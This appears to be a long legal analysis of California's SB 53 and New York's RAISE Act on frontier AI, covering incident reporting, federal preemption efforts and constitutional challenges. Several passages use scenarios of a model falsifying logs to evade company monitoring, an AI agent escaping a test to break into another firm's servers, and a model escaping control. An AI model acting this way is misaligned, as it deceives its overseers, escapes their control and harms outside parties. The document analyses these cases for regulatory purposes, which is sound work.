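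On the day the portal opened, Hochul announced a state center that will independently test frontier AI systems and train safety experts (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). Its researchers will examine whether systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them and whether they can produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The center could give DIGIT some of the technical expertise it needs. But the RAISE Act gives outside testers no right to examine unreleased models, so the center would need developers' cooperation to test them.

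A week later, Attorney General Letitia James created a unit to enforce the state's AI laws, investigate potential harms and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit. In September, James's office had also publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, so the portal may be the most direct way for employees to alert the state.

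### An incident report under New York's rules

Suppose that at 6 p.m. on Friday, 8 January 2027, a developer's engineers discover that a model has been falsifying logs to evade the company's monitoring. The model did this outside any test and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If these facts support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, the company has 72 hours, until 6 p.m. on Monday, to report it to DIGIT. The act makes no exception for weekends. California would give the company 15 days from discovery.

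The report must cover the same four points as California's form. As in California, the public can also report incidents, but DIGIT is only required to review developers' reports.

DIGIT can then send the report to other government bodies at its discretion, and it must consider sending it to the Attorney General. This is broader than California's sharing rule. If the model had attacked a city's water system, New York's act would let DIGIT give the report to the city, which SB 53 does not expressly allow. DIGIT can also share companies' summaries of risk from internal use, so New York's Attorney General could learn of dangers that California's might never hear about.

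Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using this power to send reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. This would help states that lack their own reporting laws. The main difficulty is confidentiality, because the act exempts the reports from New York's public records law but cannot exempt copies from another state's. DIGIT would probably need agreements with the other states first, and some might be unable to promise secrecy.

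Reporting an incident is not an admission that the company broke the law. The Attorney General could sue a large frontier developer if its report was late, if the incident revealed that it had not followed its framework, or if it had made a prohibited false statement. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so two late reports could cost a developer up to $4 million. The act does not expressly let DIGIT or the Attorney General order a company to fix the model or take it offline.

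### An agent that breaks into another company

New York's act defines a critical safety incident in the same four ways as California's, so its longer list of duties does not make a break-in like the one at Hugging Face easier to catch. If an AI agent escapes a test and breaks into another company's servers without injuring anyone, the provision on deception is normally the only one that would require the developer to report it.

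The arguments over whether the faked logs in the Hugging Face attack met that provision would arise in New York too. The answer would probably be the same, and only the deadline would differ.

New York's RAISE Act might cover fewer of these incidents than California's SB 53. It applies only to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, while SB 53's definition of a frontier developer has no geographic limit. A company that trained and tested an unreleased model entirely in California could argue that the RAISE Act did not cover it. If the agent broke into servers in New York, the state could reply that the model had operated there, but a court might not accept that the legislature meant "operating" to include an intrusion.

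DIGIT may be able to close part of the gap itself. It could try to use its power over additional reporting to require separate reports of serious break-ins that injure no one, though it cannot change the statutory definition. A company that objected would argue that the legislature deliberately limited incident reports to the four kinds. The act's examples of additional reporting weaken that argument somewhat, because they cover information the act does not otherwise require. But one of them concerns what follows a critical safety incident, so it applies only after one has occurred.

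### Using one framework for both states

A developer can probably use the same framework in California and New York. Anthropic and OpenAI already use their SB 53 frameworks for other regulations too. Companies that started preparing for the original RAISE Act also have a head start. Borgia, a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, saw many similarities between the framework and the original act's safety and security protocol, though the framework focuses more on assessing and mitigating risks.

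*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the two states' framework requirements identical. The ten subjects are the same, but New York requires a company to describe each of them "in detail", which California does not. OpenAI's framework covers risks from internal models "in some cases" without specifying which. That might count as describing an approach, but it is hard to call detailed. xAI refers to cyber risk tiers that it never defines, which would be even harder to defend.

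New York also requires more than the framework. A company that complies with SB 53 must still register, pay its share of the costs and prepare staff to decide over a weekend whether to report. If it has chosen to send California its internal-use summaries less often than every three months, it needs DIGIT's agreement to do the same in New York.

Using one document for both states has a drawback that companies may overlook. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its own framework, so if the shared document promises to report incidents within 72 hours and doesn't limit that promise to New York, California could enforce the shorter deadline too. Breaking any other promise in the document could bring a penalty in each state, totaling up to $2 million for a first violation and $4 million for the next. California law also requires the company to publish a justification within 30 days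 if it makes material changes to its framework to suit New York.

DIGIT's list of registered companies will be the first official sign of which developers accept that the act covers them. Those developers' frameworks will show whether they have added the detail New York asks for.

### Proposals to change the act

Hochul began talking about strengthening the RAISE Act before it took effect. At the September press conference, she said the state was considering AI "kill switches", which would let a company or the government turn off a model in an emergency. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, called this a significant about-face, because Hochul had insisted on weakening the bill a year earlier. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, she complained at the time that the bill lacked "adequate specificity".

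As Edwards pointed out, the original bill banned companies from releasing unsafe models. Under the amended act, a company's framework must describe how it reviews risks and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model. Edwards wrote that companies now only need to include a warning in their safety plans, but the act does not require them to warn that a model is unsafe.

Requiring a kill switch would probably take a new statute, because DIGIT can add only reporting and publication requirements. DIGIT could perhaps require companies to disclose whether they can shut down their models and how quickly, which would help lawmakers decide whether to require a kill switch. Delaying the act would also take legislation, because the statute sets the start date.

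The next occasion for a formal proposal is Hochul's next State of the State address; she gave this year's on 13 January. When she signed a ban on toys with AI chatbots on 24 November, she said AI regulation would be a key topic of the next address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

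## Federal efforts to override the state laws

While California and New York consider strengthening their frontier AI laws, the Trump administration wants Congress to replace state AI rules with a single national standard. By early December 2026, no federal action had overridden any part of SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect and eight days before Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directs federal agencies to act against "onerous" state AI laws until a national standard exists.

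The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Only the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress, and regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress gave them can override conflicting state law. An executive order only instructs the president's own officials, so a developer that ignored SB 53 could not use the order as a defense. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticized major news outlets for reporting that Trump had blocked the states.

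The order names only one state law, Colorado's AI Act, which banned algorithmic discrimination. But it also directs the Commerce Department to identify laws that may compel developers to "disclose or report information" in ways that violate the Constitution. That passage matches SB 53 and the RAISE Act more closely, because disclosure and reporting make up most of what the two laws require.

| Instrument | What it can do to a state law |
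|---|---|
| Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force | Ask a court to block it |
| Commerce Department's list of onerous laws | Nothing directly, but it marks laws for lawsuits and funding conditions |
| Conditions on broadband funds and other grants | Give the state a financial reason to repeal it or stop enforcing it |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding | Override conflicting disclosure rules, if Congress has given the FCC that power |
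| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | Nothing directly, but it explains when the agency thinks federal law overrides state law |

### What the agencies have done

The Justice Department set up its task force on 9 January. The department was the only agency to meet its deadline under the order, according to a June commentary by Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The task force's first success was against Colorado's law, in a case that xAI had started. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reported that the department created a separate task force in November to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

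The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March, but the department had not published it by 22 June. It is unclear whether it has done so since. *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, named SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws that the list could include. In February, two Republican representatives, Evans (2026) of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, wrote to the department asking it to include their own states' laws, Colorado's act and the RAISE Act, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026).

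Under the broadband condition, states on that list would, to the extent that federal law allows, lose access to "non-deployment" funds from a federal program for extending internet access. These funds are for purposes other than building networks. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) put the delayed money at about $20 billion and reported that the agency in charge had promised guidance for the summer. In early September, the agency said further guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). States were still waiting at the end of the month (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). Without the guidance, California and New York cannot calculate how much money they might lose by keeping their AI laws.

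California accepted $1.4 billion from the same program in November, but that money was for building networks. The conditions it disputed concerned net neutrality and telephone service, according to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026).

The order also tells agencies to consider attaching conditions to their other discretionary grants. A state that already had a conflicting AI law could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. If California signed such an agreement covering SB 53, developers would still have to publish their frameworks, but the Attorney General could not seek penalties from those that didn't. Neither California nor New York is known to have signed one.

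The FCC proceeding is the closest in subject to the two state laws. Within 90 days of the Commerce Department's list, the FCC must begin considering a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. In June, the FCC was still waiting for the list.

The FCC had already asked in September 2025 whether state AI laws were effectively prohibiting telecommunications services, which federal law bars states from doing. California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected that the agency has no authority over information services such as AI, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). Their objection looks strong in the case of SB 53, because a duty to publish a safety framework doesn't stop anyone from offering telephone or internet service.

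A federal standard could also be useful to developers without overriding anything, if Cal OES accepted it as an alternative to California's incident reporting.

The FTC missed its March deadline but later proposed a policy statement and took comments until 31 July. Under the proposal, AI companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort a model's answers for undisclosed ideological purposes. The FTC (2026) cited Colorado's law as one that federal law overrides "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The announcement did not mention SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and the theory fits them poorly because neither law tells a company to change a model's answers. *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (Jung, 2026), by a TechFreedom lawyer, also questions how far the agency's power to displace state law extends. There was no public sign of a final statement by early December.

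### Bills in Congress

Congress can override state laws, which the order cannot do, but the Senate rejected the idea in July 2025, when it voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposed a similar provision in a defense bill. The White House tried again in March 2026, using a legislative framework to ask Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens".

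| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (Senator Blackburn) | Overrides those that conflict with it | Draft, March |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senators Young and Cantwell) | No express override, according to Jung | Introduced |
| Great American AI Act (Representatives Obernolte and Trahan) | Blocks laws aimed at AI model development for three years | Draft, June |
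| Bill under negotiation by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Overrides state AI laws | Talks reported in September, no text published |
| Anthropic's draft | Overrides some state laws | Published by Politico in October, with changes promised |

Jung argued that the Young and Cantwell bill could displace state laws by implication, because it would make a federal center the main authority on AI. That seems doubtful, since the center would help agencies develop voluntary practices, and states could still require mandatory ones.

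The Great American AI Act would affect SB 53 more directly. It would override state regulation "specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development" but keep laws of general applicability and laws on what happens after deployment, including how companies distribute and offer their systems. SB 53 contains some duties of each kind:

- The framework and the internal-use risk summaries mostly concern how a company builds and uses its models before release, so California would probably lose the power to enforce them.
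- The transparency report is due when a company deploys a model, so California could argue that this duty survives.
- Incident reporting might survive for released models but not for a break-in during testing, like the one at Hugging Face.

Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI would have a better chance of surviving, because the consumer protection and public nuisance laws it cites apply to every kind of business.

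The draft would replace some state duties with federal ones. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

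The Senate negotiators discussed a bill that would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the federal government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. If the bill passed, California and New York could lose their disclosure rules, while the federal government would gain the power to block releases, which neither state has.

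Anthropic's draft also combined federal safety rules with limits on the states. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a license. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. That wording could have caused the kind of dispute the company had warned about in the debate over the House draft, when it argued that Congress should construe preemption narrowly and resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states.

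Congress had not passed any of these proposals by early December, and bills still pending when the current Congress ends in January will expire. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). By the firm's count, Democrats won 55 Senate seats, fewer than the 60 votes most bills need in practice, and neither majority is large enough to override a veto. A law replacing SB 53 and the RAISE Act would therefore need support from both parties. So would a federal safety law that left them in place, if Trump opposed it.

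### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration has meanwhile turned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump hosted technology executives for the signing of a safety pact that he called "almost a constitution", according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026).

On 3 December, the White House said six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft is not among them, although its chief executive attended the signing.

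| | White House commitments | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Six companies that agreed | Every large frontier developer within the law's reach |
| Outside auditors | Hire them by 31 December | No duty to hire any, but the framework must describe the use of third parties |
| Internal oversight | Form a safety team by 31 December | Describe internal governance in the framework, then follow it |
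| Standards | Minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | The company writes its own framework |
| Penalty for a broken commitment | None, because the pact is voluntary | Up to $1 million in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |

The pact goes further than either state's law on outside auditors. Its value will depend on what the auditors may examine and whether anyone else sees their findings. A company would not break any law by missing the December deadline.

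State law could still give the commitments some force. WilmerHale advised companies to check that their voluntary promises are consistent with their state obligations and with what they tell regulators. A developer that announced an auditor had approved its controls against catastrophic risk when no audit had taken place could violate SB 53's ban on false statements. A developer's transparency report would also cover an auditor's role in assessing a new frontier model.

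### The arguments for national and state rules

In his order, Trump argues that 50 sets of state rules make compliance harder, especially for startups, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025) that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. They warned that proposals in California and New York risked imposing costs on the rest of the country that far outweighed the local benefits. They also argued that inaction by Congress does not entitle states to pass sweeping laws.

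The argument about startups is weak against these two laws, because their heavier duties apply only to large developers. The patchwork argument is also weaker here than for AI laws in general, because New York copied most of California's wording. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, points to signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the laws in California, New York and Illinois. But each new state could add its own deadline, registration fee or reporting form, as New York did.

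Bonta argues that states are "on the front lines of consumer protection" and can respond quickly as technology changes. He and the other attorneys general told the FCC that states are often the first to receive complaints and spot harmful practices. This is a better argument for state laws on chatbots or deepfakes than for SB 53, because few consumers could tell that a model was helping someone build a weapon. For catastrophic risk, the states' best argument is that no federal law yet requires the same disclosures.

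In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties also urged Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). They can support federal safety rules without supporting the repeal of state ones, because Congress could set a minimum and let states go further.

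### Whether the pressure has changed anything in the states

There is no public evidence that federal pressure has delayed or weakened either state's implementation. Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In November, New York opened its registration portal and California's government recommended mandatory audits and shutdown powers, although the Trump administration had spent almost a year warning states against such laws.

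New York narrowed the RAISE Act after Trump signed the order, but Hochul had her own objections to the original bill, and matching California's law also addressed the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. Bonta has not announced a lawsuit under SB 53. However, he had practical reasons to prefer older laws in the OpenAI case, and suing a leading U.S. AI developer does not suggest caution toward Washington.

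## Court challenges and the constitutional arguments

As of early December 2026, there were no publicly known lawsuits over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But companies and business groups have challenged other state laws on AI and corporate disclosure. The rulings in those cases suggest which parts of the two frontier AI laws would be hardest to defend.

### Why nobody has sued

To challenge a law in federal court, a company needs standing, meaning the law injures it, or soon will, in a way that a court order could fix. Large frontier developers would qualify most easily, because they must pay for compliance and risk penalties. Smaller frontier developers face no civil penalty under SB 53, so they would have more trouble showing that the state threatens them. A trade association could sue on behalf of its members. In each case, a company would probably have to acknowledge that it had trained or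 started to train a model above the computing threshold. California does not otherwise require companies to declare this.

The few companies with standing have little reason to sue. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it, and xAI states in its framework that the framework complies with the law. The law's burdens are also light, because companies decide what to promise and the maximum penalty for one violation could be less than the cost of taking a constitutional case to the Supreme Court.

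A company also loses little by waiting, because it could raise the same constitutional arguments in its defense if the Attorney General sued it under SB 53.

### xAI's suits against other state AI laws

xAI has been less reluctant to challenge other state laws. On 9 April 2026, it sued over Colorado's AI Act, which required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026), the company claimed violations of the First Amendment, the dormant Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection. The Justice Department, which had set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, joined the suit on 24 April with an equal protection argument, as LexisNexis' *Trump Administration Joins Challenge to CO's AI Law* (2026) reported.

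xAI then agreed to wait until Colorado had finished writing its rules before seeking a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law while a case continues. In return, the state agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had decided that request, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. By July, Colorado had repealed the rules, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. No court is known to have ruled on xAI's claims, and courts normally dismiss challenges to repealed laws.

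In July, xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", which means adding realistic intimate body parts to someone's picture. The Justice Department supported xAI in this case too (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September, the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed to sue. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI appealed the same day.

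A company seeking an urgent order against SB 53 would face a similar objection, because it would have complied with the law for 11 months. A challenge to the RAISE Act would come before the act took effect, but more than eight months after Governor Hochul signed the amended version.

The case closest to a challenge to SB 53 concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague.

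Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block AB 2013, California's AI training data disclosure law, on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because the training data summaries it requires help people choose between AI models. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its First Amendment claim, but xAI had not shown that this was likely. He also found that xAI had not identified its trade secrets specifically enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

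xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Its opening brief argued that California had relied only on "consumer curiosity", which is not a sufficient state interest, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California answered that the law serves an important interest in transparency (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

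A ruling for xAI on trade secrets would matter less for SB 53, which lets companies redact them. Sokhansanj (2026) calls such provisions a "safety valve" in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. But a broad ruling on compelled speech could affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warned.

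### Compelled speech and the duty to publish a framework

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive this test.
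- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Bernal used this test.
- Under *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case, the state may require commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, as long as they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass.

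A Ninth Circuit ruling on 9 November 2026 made it harder to predict which test would apply to SB 53. The US Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several California business groups had sued to block two climate disclosure laws (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wrote one of those laws (The Dispute Index, *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit*, 2026).

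The Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It treated those figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. But it applied strict scrutiny to the requirement to report climate-related financial risk and found it likely unconstitutional. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected that companies had to predict uncertain events and make value judgments on a politically contested subject, within a structure the state prescribed.

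A large frontier developer could make much the same objection to the framework SB 53 requires. The developer must explain, under the state's ten headings, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and how that risk affects its decisions to release models. Experts disagree on these judgments, which concern disasters that have not happened. A company that considers the danger imaginary would still have to write about it in the state's terms. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online services to report how their products might expose children to harmful content and what they would do about it. The section of a framework on internal use is especially hard to call commercial speech, because no customer is buying a model that only the developer's staff can use.

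California's best answer is that a framework describes procedures the company chooses itself. The Ninth Circuit blocked a law on social media reports in 2024 because it required platforms to give opinions on subjects such as hate speech and misinformation, but the court suggested that a state could require them to publish their existing policies. A developer can write in its framework that it considers a risk negligible. Customers may also want the information, since a hospital choosing a model has good reason to ask how its developer tests for dangerous behavior.

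If the court applied strict scrutiny anyway, California would have a stronger interest than it had in the climate case, because preventing mass deaths is more compelling than informing investors. It would have more trouble showing that the law is narrowly tailored. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that California could have encouraged voluntary climate reports, and the Legislature's findings in SB 53 acknowledge that major AI developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The state would need to prove that voluntary publication was not enough and that mandatory publication makes a catastrophe less likely. It has some evidence that voluntary publication was inadequate, because the disclosures were uneven, but little evidence that a mandate reduces the risk.

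Legal commentators disagree about how far states may go in requiring disclosure. The law professor Robert Post has argued that a mandatory commercial disclosure does not threaten the speaker's autonomy and can serve the First Amendment by giving the public accurate information. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) quotes him in a brief supporting AB 2013 and compares a training-data summary to a list of ingredients. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also defends transparency laws, as a way to break large companies' control over information about their systems. Some judges and businesses would limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that correct deceptive advertising, which Sokhansanj and Arnold describe as a minority position. If that position prevailed, California would have to defend SB 53's public disclosures under at least intermediate scrutiny.

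The Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind courts in New York, which follow the Second Circuit. The Second Circuit has upheld mandatory labels on products containing mercury. But the RAISE Act's requirement to register before deploying a model gives companies an additional argument. If a court accepted xAI's argument in Colorado that an AI model is a form of expression, a company could challenge the registration requirement as forcing it to get a license to speak. The state could reply that the requirement applies regardless of a model's output, and that officials cannot refuse a statement that is complete.

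### The dormant Commerce Clause and internal-use summaries

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states. Courts can also strike down a state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses equally if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though most of the farms were in other states. It rejected the argument that a state law is almost always invalid if it in practice controls business elsewhere.

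This claim is strongest against SB 53's requirement that developers report a summary of the risks from using their models internally. California's pork law applied to meat sold in the state, but SB 53's definition of a frontier developer requires no connection to California. Read literally, the act could require a Texas company to report to Cal OES on a model used only by its staff in Texas. *Ross* does not clearly protect a law that regulates activity with no connection to the state.

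California could answer that SB 53 treats local and outside companies alike, and that several of the companies it most likely covers have their headquarters in the state. A court could also avoid the problem by reading SB 53 to cover only companies with some connection to California. The RAISE Act already contains such a limit for New York.

The claim is weaker for companies that do business in California. Under *Ross*, a challenger must show a substantial burden on interstate commerce before it can use Perault and Ramaswamy's argument about costs to the rest of the country. Periodically summarizing assessments it has already made is a small burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

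### Vagueness and incident reports

A law is unconstitutionally vague if it does not give people fair notice of what it requires or is so unclear that it invites arbitrary enforcement. Courts usually allow more imprecision in business regulation than in criminal laws or restrictions on speech.

In SB 53, the duty to report incidents of deception is the most vulnerable to this claim. A developer must decide whether a model's behavior "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", but the act gives no method for measuring the increase. New York's shorter deadline makes the decision harder. A company could also argue that the Attorney General alone decides whom to sue. xAI made a similar argument about arbitrary enforcement in Colorado, according to *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* in Mealey's.

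The state's best answer is that the rest of the definition is clear enough for specialists, because it limits the duty to deception meant to defeat the developer's controls. Bernal reasoned similarly about AB 2013, where he thought that "high-level summary" might be unclear alone but that the list of topics after it probably gave enough guidance. He also refused to consider problems that xAI did not face, so a company would have a better case with a real incident that it could not classify. OpenAI might have had such an incident in the attack on Hugging Face, but Cal OES said that it did not meet the threshold, so OpenAI faced little threat of a penalty that it could challenge.

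The vagueness claim is much weaker against the duty to follow a framework, because companies write their own frameworks. OpenAI has called its framework's wording "ambiguous", but that ambiguity is hard to attribute to the Legislature.

### Preemption by existing federal law

Federal law can override a state law in three ways. Congress can do so expressly, it can regulate a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states, or the two laws can conflict. The laws conflict if nobody can obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

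This is currently the weakest of the four arguments because Congress has passed no law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. The business groups in the climate case could at least point to a major federal statute, the Clean Air Act.

A company's strongest claim would probably concern classified information. Suppose a developer is working with a federal intelligence agency when its model escapes control and injures someone. The developer might have to report the incident to Cal OES even though federal secrecy law bars it from disclosing some details. SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish, but not their incident reports.

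Even then, federal law would probably displace the state duty only for the classified details. SB 53 requires a short and plain description of an incident, so the developer could often report that it had happened without revealing those details.

### The most and least exposed duties

The duty to publish a framework looks the most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, at least in California, because it most closely resembles the climate-risk reporting requirement that the Ninth Circuit found likely unconstitutional. The duty to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, looks the least vulnerable. Those facts require almost no judgment and describe a product people can use, so they are closer to the emissions figures the court allowed.

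The summaries of catastrophic risk assessments in transparency reports mix facts, such as test scores, with predictions, such as a conclusion that a model poses little risk of catastrophe. Incident reports are less vulnerable to a compelled speech claim because they mostly describe past events and go to the state in confidence. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit treated drug manufacturers' mandatory reports to a state agency as commercial speech.

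Striking down the duty to publish a framework would weaken SB 53 the most, because a company cannot violate a framework it never had to publish. A court would then have to decide whether the rest of the law could stand. The Ninth Circuit left a similar question about one of the climate laws to the trial court. That ruling is preliminary, and the full Ninth Circuit could still rehear the appeal.

In July, before the climate ruling, two opponents of xAI's suit over AB 2013 told Transformer that they expected California to win. The ruling gives challengers a better argument against risk disclosures than against factual summaries of training data.

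A company that overturned the framework duty could end up with stricter rules. The Ninth Circuit faulted the climate-risk law partly because California could have regulated emissions directly. The equivalent for AI would be binding safety standards, which Newsom's administration recommended in November. Such standards would control how companies test and release models, so they would be less vulnerable to a compelled speech claim. But they would cost more to meet, which would strengthen a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause.
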